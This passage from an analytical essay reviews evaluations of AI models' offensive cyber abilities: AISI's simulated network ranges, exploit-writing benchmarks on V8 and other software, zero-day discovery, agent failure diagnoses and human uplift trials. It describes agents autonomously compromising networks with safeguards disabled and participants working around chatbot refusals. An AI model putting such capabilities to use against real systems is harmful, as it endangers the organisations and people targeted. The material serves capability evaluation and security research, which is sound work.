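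Without a token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, but the results depend heavily on how high the limit is. For the best models, AISI found that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task is 12 hours. The higher limit also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper.

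A longer horizon can come from more knowledge rather than better reasoning. Suppose an expert needs eight hours for a task and spends six of them reading about an unfamiliar file format. A model that learned the format in training can skip those six hours, yet it will be credited with completing an eight-hour task. AISI notes that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard and struggle with others that people do quickly.

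If general improvement drives progress in hacking, this trend should be similar to the one in software engineering, and it is. METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons for software engineering, and AISI calculates from METR's results that these have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. But programming and hacking share so many skills that we can't tell from this similarity which of those skills improved.

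### Equal skill, unequal attacks

A better way to separate skill at single tasks from the ability to chain them is to compare two models on a long attack after finding that they do equally well on single tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides such a pair. It set out to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

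AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, ranging from puzzles for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, however, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It reached step 11 on average, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

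GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but fell behind it on the range, which suggests that a long attack takes more than the knowledge and skills that narrow tasks require. The difference in token budgets doesn't seem to explain the gap. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for a narrow task and 100 million for the range, but GLM-5.2 still matched the same models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each narrow task. It apparently used extra tokens well on a single problem and fell behind only when the problems formed a chain.

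For closed models, results from the two kinds of test have agreed more closely. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones equally often.

The open-weight comparison is less precise than lags in months suggest. The four-month and seven-month lags correspond to consecutive Anthropic releases, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 respectively. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has few ranges. It also warns that a stall doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long period.

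GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This pattern hints at a missing skill, because a model that gradually lost track of its plan would probably have slowed down sooner. But these are averages over ten runs, and step 11 may also be where an agent first needs something it found much earlier.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points instead to a problem with long attacks. On Irregular's challenges, GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but never solved one. Kimi K3 did better, and Irregular credits it with keeping track of the attack, reading tool output correctly and recovering from failed approaches. But Kimi K3 is also better at writing exploits. In UK AISI / CAISI's tests, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench,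 which measures how well a model can write an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3's advantage on long attacks could therefore come from skill at writing exploits, persistence or both.

Kimi K3's results also show that a long attack and a difficult exploit require different abilities. The model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs, but in the 41 ExploitBench tests it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in an average of 20 tests. An agent can evidently take over a small, undefended network without being able to write a modern browser exploit. Although one success is slim evidence, this supports the weak form of the thesis, which concerns only ordinary attacks.

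A cheap model might make up for its weakness by making more attempts. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a range cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. If each run independently had a 3% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 70 succeeded. More runs won't help, though, if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

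### Where agents get stuck

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of individual attacks, because scores alone can't explain why an agent stalls. The agents attempted two attacks on a simulated company network with several Windows domains, which are groups of machines and accounts managed together. In the first, the agent starts on an ordinary workstation with few permissions. In the second, it starts with administrator rights on a server and has to go through other machines to reach a restricted file.

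The agents worked with three levels of help. In one version, a human expert supplied an ordered list of nine or ten subtasks and a way to check each. In another, the model received the goal and wrote its own list. In the third, it received the goal and decided what to do as it explored the network.

For each combination of model, attack and level of help, the researchers selected the run with the most progress. Five other language models then each classified the main cause of difficulty from the full record. Execution meant the strategy was sound but the agent got the command, tool or account wrong. Planning covered missing steps, steps in the wrong order and unchecked assumptions. Recovery meant the agent did not change its approach despite evidence of its mistake. The table shows the most common verdict for each of the four models with the most complete results: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview,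 Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Help given to the agent | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's list of subtasks | Execution for three models, a tie between execution and planning for one | Planning for two, recovery for one, a tie between planning and recovery for one |
| Model's own list | Planning for all four | Execution for three, a tie between execution and planning for one |
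| Goal only | Planning for two, recovery for one, a tie between planning and the scaffold for one | Planning for three, incomplete for one |

As one might expect, agents given a good plan for the first attack mostly had trouble with commands. When they had to make their own plan, the plan was the main problem. This result alone does not establish that planning is the deeper weakness or that expert help removes it.

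In the second attack, the agents instead had more trouble with planning when they had the expert's list than when they wrote their own. They still had to plan each subtask on the expert's list, and the judges faulted them for using passwords and permissions they had not checked. Even with the list, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks. When the agents wrote their own lists, most got stuck trying to install a program on another machine, for example because they named the wrong file or left a placeholder in the command. The main obstacle therefore depended on the attack as well as on whether the agents had the expert's list.

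One recurring mistake resembles the false beliefs that make retries useless. An agent would obtain the password for an account in one domain and assume it also worked for an account in another. When the login failed, the agent switched tools but kept the assumption. In the first attack, the judges saw no meaningful change of approach in 5 of 20 verdicts when the agents had the expert's list, 15 of 20 when they wrote their own, and all 20 when they had only the goal. Opus 4.5, working from its own list, was an exception and gave up an unsuccessful method of extracting passwords, guessed passwords instead and completed the attack.

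Some agents also did not notice when a step had failed. After each step, a second copy of the model checked whether it had worked, and sometimes concluded that a program was working because it had started. The agent then built on the failed step. This checking or another part of the scaffold was listed as a contributing cause in 72% to 100% of the verdicts, depending on the attack and the level of help.

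Lohrasbi and colleagues present these findings as a diagnosis of selected runs, not a measure of how often each problem occurs. The full study has only 29 complete sets of five verdicts, 23 of them for the four models in the table. At least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of those 23, and no human expert checked their conclusions. The researchers chose the best runs, so the agents' more typical failures may look different. The simulated network had no active defender, and all four models date from 2025.

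The judges' list of causes has no category for missing knowledge, which is a more basic limitation when comparing knowledge and reasoning. An agent that tries a password in the wrong domain may not know how Windows domains treat accounts, or it may know the rule and fail to apply it. A judge who suspected that the agent didn't know the rule would have had to choose planning, execution or "other" as the cause.

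## Unfamiliar targets and new vulnerabilities

An agent's transcript rarely shows whether the agent lacked a fact or failed to use it. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting tasks whose solutions were unpublished at the model's training cutoff. The model can't recall such a solution, so it has to work one out from its general knowledge and what it finds on the target.

### Remembered answers

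Contamination can make a test of old flaws easier for each new generation of models, even if their reasoning doesn't improve, because descriptions, patches and exploits keep accumulating in public text. Even if the exact answer is missing from the training data, a model may have read about a similar flaw in the same program or may remember only which approach succeeded, and either would let it skip much of the search.

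OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model received the description and patch of a 2023 flaw in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but failed to write a working exploit for it. The model then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, sketched an exploit for that one and used it to run its own code.

Contamination matters most for the strong form of the thesis, which holds that missing facts are what limit models. A newer model may beat an older one on old flaws simply because it has read more of the answers, which would fit the strong form. But if it also does better, with the same files and tools, on flaws for which no answer existed for either model to read, it must have improved at something other than remembering answers. Contamination hardly matters for the weak form, because an attacker who finds an unpatched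 server gains as much from a remembered exploit as from a new one.

Even a new flaw usually belongs to a known class, and exploits for different flaws share techniques. For example, once an attacker can read and change a browser engine's memory at will, much of the remaining work is similar to earlier exploits, whatever the original flaw. A model tested on new flaws therefore can't recall the finished exploit, but it may still recall the class of flaw or the technique.

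### Mythos Preview and old browser flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Two that were hard enough appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on both.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, created ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable program and the patch, and tries to achieve as many as it can of 16 increasingly severe effects. It must first reach the faulty code and trigger the fault. It then tries to gain control of the memory inside V8's sandbox, which separates a web page's data from the rest of the program. Next it tries to escape the sandbox, and finally to run code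 of its choice in the V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a tab. Programs check each effect and repeat the exploit with different memory layouts, so an address copied from an earlier run won't work.

Every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models gained any control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did this with the standard scaffold. The only other success on the public scoreboard used a proprietary scaffold and worked on two flaws. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

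All the models had the same information about each flaw, so the weaker ones were limited by their ability to turn it into an exploit. But the flaws were old, and Mythos Preview may have known more about how others had exploited them.

Lee gives a reason to think that recall was not the whole explanation. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for the 2023 flaw that Astra later failed to exploit, and it worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits depended partly on luck. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He writes that there was no public information on the technique. Mythos Preview therefore devised an apparently unpublished technique for this flaw, while Astra fell back on memory.

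The second test was ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. An attempt counts as a success only if another model judges that the agent captured the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. Mythos Preview had 157 successes and captured another 69 flags through different flaws. Opus 4.6 had 15 successes and captured another 21 flags that way. The models may have found those other flaws during the test or remembered them.

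ExploitBench has no such judge, so an exploit that uses another flaw can apparently still score. Astra scored 100%, meaning it ran its own code in at least one of five attempts at every flaw. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Recall or very high skill could explain this result, and OpenAI warns that exposure to the old flaws may have inflated it.

### Flaws that became public after training

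OpenAI then built a newer version of the test to exclude remembered answers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws from 13 Chrome releases, which became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off. In each task, the agent must use the named flaw to run its own code in V8 and in official versions of Chrome for Linux.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's success rate as 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, but OpenAI attributes this to a limit of 300 turns per attempt. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which is a fairer comparison. Since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, the figures are presumably averages over several attempts.

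The drop from 100% to 39% is not a reliable measure of how much Astra had remembered. The perfect score counted the best of five attempts, while 39% seems to be an average. The selection of flaws also differed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that experts knew or strongly suspected that the 41 older flaws would let an attacker run code. OpenAI cautions that some of the 20 newer ones may not, so a perfect score on the newer set may be impossible.

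The gap between the two models is better evidence. Sol is the older model, so it presumably had no access to published exploits for these flaws either, yet Astra succeeded more than three times as often. Remembered exploits can't explain that difference, though Astra may have known more about V8 in general. While working on these flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI designed and ran the test and all 20 flaws are in one program.

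Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They tested models on 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after every model's knowledge cut-off. The models had to find each flaw themselves and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 within eight attempts each. It took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next-best model. With so few contracts, the total depends heavily on whether a model can exploit the ones holding the most money.

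SRE-Bench tests models on software that nobody outside its development has seen. It consists of 262 compiled versions of 19 privately written programs, and the agent has to work out how they function without the source code. A version counts as solved only if the agent meets six objectives. Astra solved 88.0% of the versions on a single attempt and 99.2% over four attempts. Sol solved 55.9% on a single attempt and 68.7% over four.

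Astra can't have read about these particular programs, and their unfamiliarity hardly hindered it. However, understanding a program is only part of attacking it, and the 262 versions come from only 19 programs, so they are not independent tests. The programs are also in common languages such as C and Rust, so a model can draw on a great deal of knowledge about what compiled code looks like.

### Real products with no planted flaw

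Both V8 tests give the agent a flaw to exploit. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, the agent gets only an objective, such as reading protected data, and a current commercial or open-source product to attack. The challenges have no planted flaws or predetermined attack paths. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
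|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels seem to be poor predictions. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This is unsurprising because one can hardly tell how difficult an undiscovered flaw will be to find.

The totals don't measure new discoveries, because some challenges let the agent use a known flaw in a realistic configuration. But Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, although Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past. Both were memory errors,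 perhaps the best-documented class of flaw. The third, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra found it by taking apart the relevant system software and testing the attack on its own databases. The flaws were new, but programmers have made these kinds of mistakes for decades.

Astra's lead over Sol was much smaller on Irregular's well-defined tasks than on long scenarios with many stages. Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and Sol 94%, and on finding and exploiting flaws they averaged 100% and 85%. On the long scenarios, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. AISI had found the same pattern when it compared open-weight and closed models, where models that did equally well on narrow tasks performed differently on a long attack.

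OpenAI's own zero-day tests support the same conclusion. One of them, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets that resemble software in the company's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. With the source code available, Astra broke into ten targets and Sol into one.

OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents and had it attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the browser version it targeted lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the kernel, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

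These successes seem to contradict Irregular's finding that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently. Irregular's agents also had no access to the public internet, and OpenAI let its agents work on a single target for more than a day. Irregular ran its tests in cooperation with OpenAI, so neither set of results is fully independent.

In an example from AISI, the difficulty lay in combining steps. A misconfigured cloud system let an ordinary user reach other users' data, but only through a chain of five independent steps. A model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

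### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder successor to The Last Ones with no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separate Active Directory systems, one each for the company's general business, its administration and its research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models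 crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no password. It is told only its goal, which is to take control of the research system by recovering the scrambled form in which Windows stores the main administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and Sol.

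| Model | Median time per solution | Median cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' methods matter more for the thesis than their speed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

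Much of this work still drew on published knowledge. AISI mentions network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography, and the network ran on Active Directory, which is well documented. The models had to find an unfamiliar route through familiar products. Sol was presumably trained on a great deal of text about the same products and still failed, so general familiarity with them was not enough. It may have lacked some specialised fact that the newer models had learned, but even with that fact it would still have had to work out which experiment to run next.

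The most serious caveat is that the models could skip the step of breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had intended to come first. A mistake in the router's configuration let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and so reach protected internal services. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but not of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to fix the isolation and to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

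Detection software ran automatically on the network while the models worked, but no security team, human or AI, investigated its alarms or responded to them. The median run by the faster model lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent team some time to notice it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade such a team.

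Other conditions made the task easier. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, which intruders often steal to move between machines. The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later, so an up-to-date network might have been harder to attack. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The goal was narrow, since the agent did not have to steal files or keep its access.

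Some conditions worked against the models. They had no internet access. The network was also small and tidy, with no real users and no old, forgotten systems, which are often the easiest way through a company's network. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. This makes it hard to predict how the models would do on a more typical network. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

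### Small models and the missing search

Such results could suggest that only the newest models can do this work, but the security start-up AISLE disputes this for detecting flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the advantage lies in the system around a model and the security expertise that goes into that system. AISLE sells a product that uses various companies' models to find and repair flaws, so it competes with Anthropic's offerings and benefits if customers accept this argument.

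Fort tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, giving them only the relevant code. The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an outsider take full control of a machine that shares files over a network. All eight models recognised it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

Several of these models date from 2025, before the flaw became public, so they can't have memorised it. They recognised a familiar class of mistake in code they were given. Fort's question also came close to stating the problem, since it included the facts that the function processes data from the network and that the sender controls a certain length.

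After a critic pointed out that one model also reported a flaw in the repaired version, Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. The table also includes his assessment of how well each model explained the OpenBSD wrap-around flaw described earlier.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired code | Explanation of the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Complete |
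| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Called the code secure |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Missed it |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Missed it |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Partly correct |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Dismissed the wrap-around |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. At that rate, a model that found all ten serious flaws in a project with 10,000 functions would also produce about 6,660 false reports. The real rate would probably be lower, because most code looks less suspicious than a function that someone has just repaired. But finding a flaw in a large program requires rejecting thousands of harmless functions, and Fort's experiment removed nearly all of that work. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the experiment, makes the same objection.

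Fort acknowledges that he did not test whether small models can find and exploit flaws on their own. He expects a good scaffold to select the code and filter out false alarms. As evidence that AISLE's full system does this, he writes in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the system found six confirmed zero-days in curl after Mythos Preview had scanned it and found one. This is his own account of his company's product, and it concerns the whole system rather than the small models in the experiment.

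Another of Fort's tests suggests that recognizing a familiar pattern can mislead a model. He showed more than 25 models a few lines of Java that look vulnerable to a textbook database attack but are safe, because the program discards the user's input before it reaches the database. Many large models reported a vulnerability, while some small ones correctly traced the input and found that it was discarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced it incorrectly. The code comes from a well-known set of exercises that Fort thinks is almost certainly in the training data of large models, so familiarity didn't guarantee the right answer.

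The OpenBSD flaw also required the models to reason, and only one of the eight explained it completely. Success on the FreeBSD flaw did not predict success on this one. For example, Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but called the OpenBSD code robust.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic and AISLE disagree partly because they emphasise different abilities. Epoch AI assesses the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities separately, and finds much stronger evidence of a large improvement in exploitation than in discovery.

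Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early doubts about Mythos Preview arose because testers had used an earlier version, or benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

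Epoch found no public benchmark for finding new vulnerabilities that was still hard enough, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations recorded. In May 2026, the month after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, this number was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found little more in curl, which several AI scanners had already checked.

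Fort's experiment fits this account. It is evidence that weaker models could already spot some serious flaws once directed to the right place, but it provides little evidence about exploitation. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw when the attack was too large for the available space. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible to him, but nobody tested them.

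The ability to write exploits also makes a model more useful for finding vulnerabilities. It can prove that a suspected flaw is real by writing a working exploit, so people waste less time on false reports. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery may come from this.

Epoch published its analysis in June 2026, before Astra was tested. FrontierCyber and Sandbox Bench have since provided harder tests that include discovery, and Astra did far better than Sol on both. Neither test separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, so Astra's entire lead could come from better exploitation.

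### Where recall still matters

Recognising a familiar kind of mistake in short code still looks mostly like recall, or at least like applying a remembered pattern. Small models can do it, and they often still report the mistake after someone has fixed it. High scores on old, well-known flaws are also doubtful evidence of any other ability, as Astra's switch to a remembered exploit shows.

Success is harder to attribute to recall when a model exploits a flaw that became public after its training, analyses a private program, or finds a route through a network whose designers did not plant one. These tasks still require a great deal of knowledge. But if the strong form of the thesis were true, better reasoning without new facts would change little, and in these tests an older model with the same source code or the same access did much worse. The strong form could hold only if Astra had learned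 a large body of general security knowledge that Sol had missed. General improvement in reasoning and coding is a simpler explanation, although nobody has varied knowledge and reasoning separately in models this capable.

There is less evidence that models can find new kinds of flaw. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but, according to Epoch, said it had not uncovered any entirely new class of vulnerability. The zero-days Irregular describes are also of familiar kinds. However, Lee's example and the experiments in Zero Energy suggest that models can now devise exploitation techniques they have not read about.

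## How much models help people attack, as measured in trials

The models that solved Zero Energy worked alone, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A model's own skill is a poor guide to how much it would help, because a model that is good at hacking can add little to what a skilled attacker already achieves, and one that fails at whole attacks can still get a beginner past an obstacle.

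### Success with AI minus success without it

In its simplest form, uplift is a difference between two success rates for similar people:

U = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

The measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, which is the success rate without AI. Suppose beginners with a chatbot break into an unpatched server in 60% of attempts. If beginners with only a textbook succeed in 5%, the uplift is 55 percentage points. If beginners without the chatbot can also search the web and download ready-made attack tools, they might succeed in 40%, and the uplift falls to 20 points. A professional who succeeds 95% of the time with or without the chatbot gains nothing by this measure, though she may finish sooner.

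Web access reduces a model's benefit to attackers most when the flaw is already known, because an attacker who can copy the exploit from a web page gains little from a model that has memorized it.

People who choose to use AI may be more skilled, more motivated or better equipped than those who don't, in which case they would do better even if the AI didn't help. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning AI access at random, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

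A full comparison also includes the model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and models alone. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups of novices. Comparing assisted novices with models alone shows whether the person improves or worsens the model's results.

### What each explanation predicts for people

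If an ordinary attack mostly requires facts, a novice who can ask a model for them should gain a lot. An expert should gain little in her own field but more outside it. It should also hardly matter whether the model gives advice or runs the commands itself.

If the hard part of an attack is choosing, carrying out and revising the steps, a chatbot's advice should help a novice start an attack but not finish it. Experts might then gain more than novices, because they can tell good advice from bad and notice when a plan has failed. An agent that acts for the novice should help much more than a chatbot with the same knowledge.

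The difficulty of the test can hide either pattern. An expert who already solves every challenge can't solve more with AI, and a novice facing a challenge that is far too hard will fail even with AI. A chatbot's advice also contains both facts and reasoning, so a trial that finds uplift doesn't show which one helped.

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

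The participants were either novices or "technical" users, some of whom had a background in security. They attempted three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

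A rough calculation suggests that the trial was too small to show whether AI helped novices. If it had equal numbers of novices and technical users, each comparison involved about 40 people with AI and 40 without. With completion rates around 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points, so the gain for novices could be anything from slightly below zero to 38 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical users would be even less certain, with a margin of about 28 points.

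Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so those results can't distinguish useless advice from advice that got people much further but not to the end. They do show that a chatbot of that period didn't make most participants capable of completing such an attack.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave participants some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which is a boost to every task in the chain.

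Help from AI on an early step can raise the final completion rate, even if AI gives no help later. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who pass the first question from 40% to 60%, and half of the remaining people pass each later question, with or without AI. Two questions later, 15% of the AI group and 10% of the others remain. The gain has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5, so a trial that reported only completed attacks would probably miss most of the help people received.

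This pattern fits the view that carrying out an attack is harder than learning about it. The first steps of an attack are usually the best documented, and a chatbot can explain them well. But later steps may also require rarer facts that these models lacked, and novices may have run out of time or patience.

The speedup was also larger for novices, though again the result was not statistically significant. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed, so they could be biased despite random assignment. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, including their times would understate the speedup.

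The trial tested commercial chatbots as sold, so the measured uplift may be lower than the same models would give without safeguards, by an unknown amount. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of the AI group, had to spend time sending three or more follow-up messages.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to newer models working without human participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the computation cost less than $20 in total. People in the trial had been given eight hours and had almost never solved the harder challenges.

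The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding. This supports the weak form of the thesis in one respect, because the agents didn't need an expert to supply facts about the targets. It doesn't show that facts were enough, since the agents also planned the attacks and ran the commands.

A person who uses a chatbot has to describe the situation, understand the reply, type the command, and decide which part of the output to report back. They can leave out a detail or introduce an error in each exchange. An agent reads the output directly and can correct a failed command within seconds. The novice no longer has to turn a sound idea into a working command, a step at which earlier agents often failed.

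But the retest had no human participants, control group or random assignment, so it was not a second randomised trial. Its operators were researchers who already knew the challenges. They used newer models, replaced the chatbot with an agent, and removed the need for a novice to interpret the advice, so we can't tell how much of the large improvement came from each change.

The researchers also saw at least one agent save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target. They present this as a separate risk, because an attacker's agent might exploit a system that its owner has only partly cleaned up. As a result, not all of the recorded times and costs are for attacks that started from scratch.

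Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges in under an hour. This is reasonable, but it is an inference. On the harder chains the baseline is close to zero, so if the agent nearly always succeeds once set up, the uplift is roughly the share of novices who can set it up. Nobody has measured that share. Some novices would fail to install the program, meet a refusal they couldn't get past, or wait for an hour on a process that had stopped.

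### The same models, with and without a person

A student competition provides better evidence on whether the person or the model was the obstacle, because people and agents used the same models on the same challenges. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 entrants to a 24-hour university CTF. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never played before. The 17 challenges were written for the event, so no model could have seen their solutions.

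Participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran four agent systems on the same challenges, each with all three models. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt.

| Agent system | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
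|---|---|---|---|
| A company's proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Cybench's agent | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

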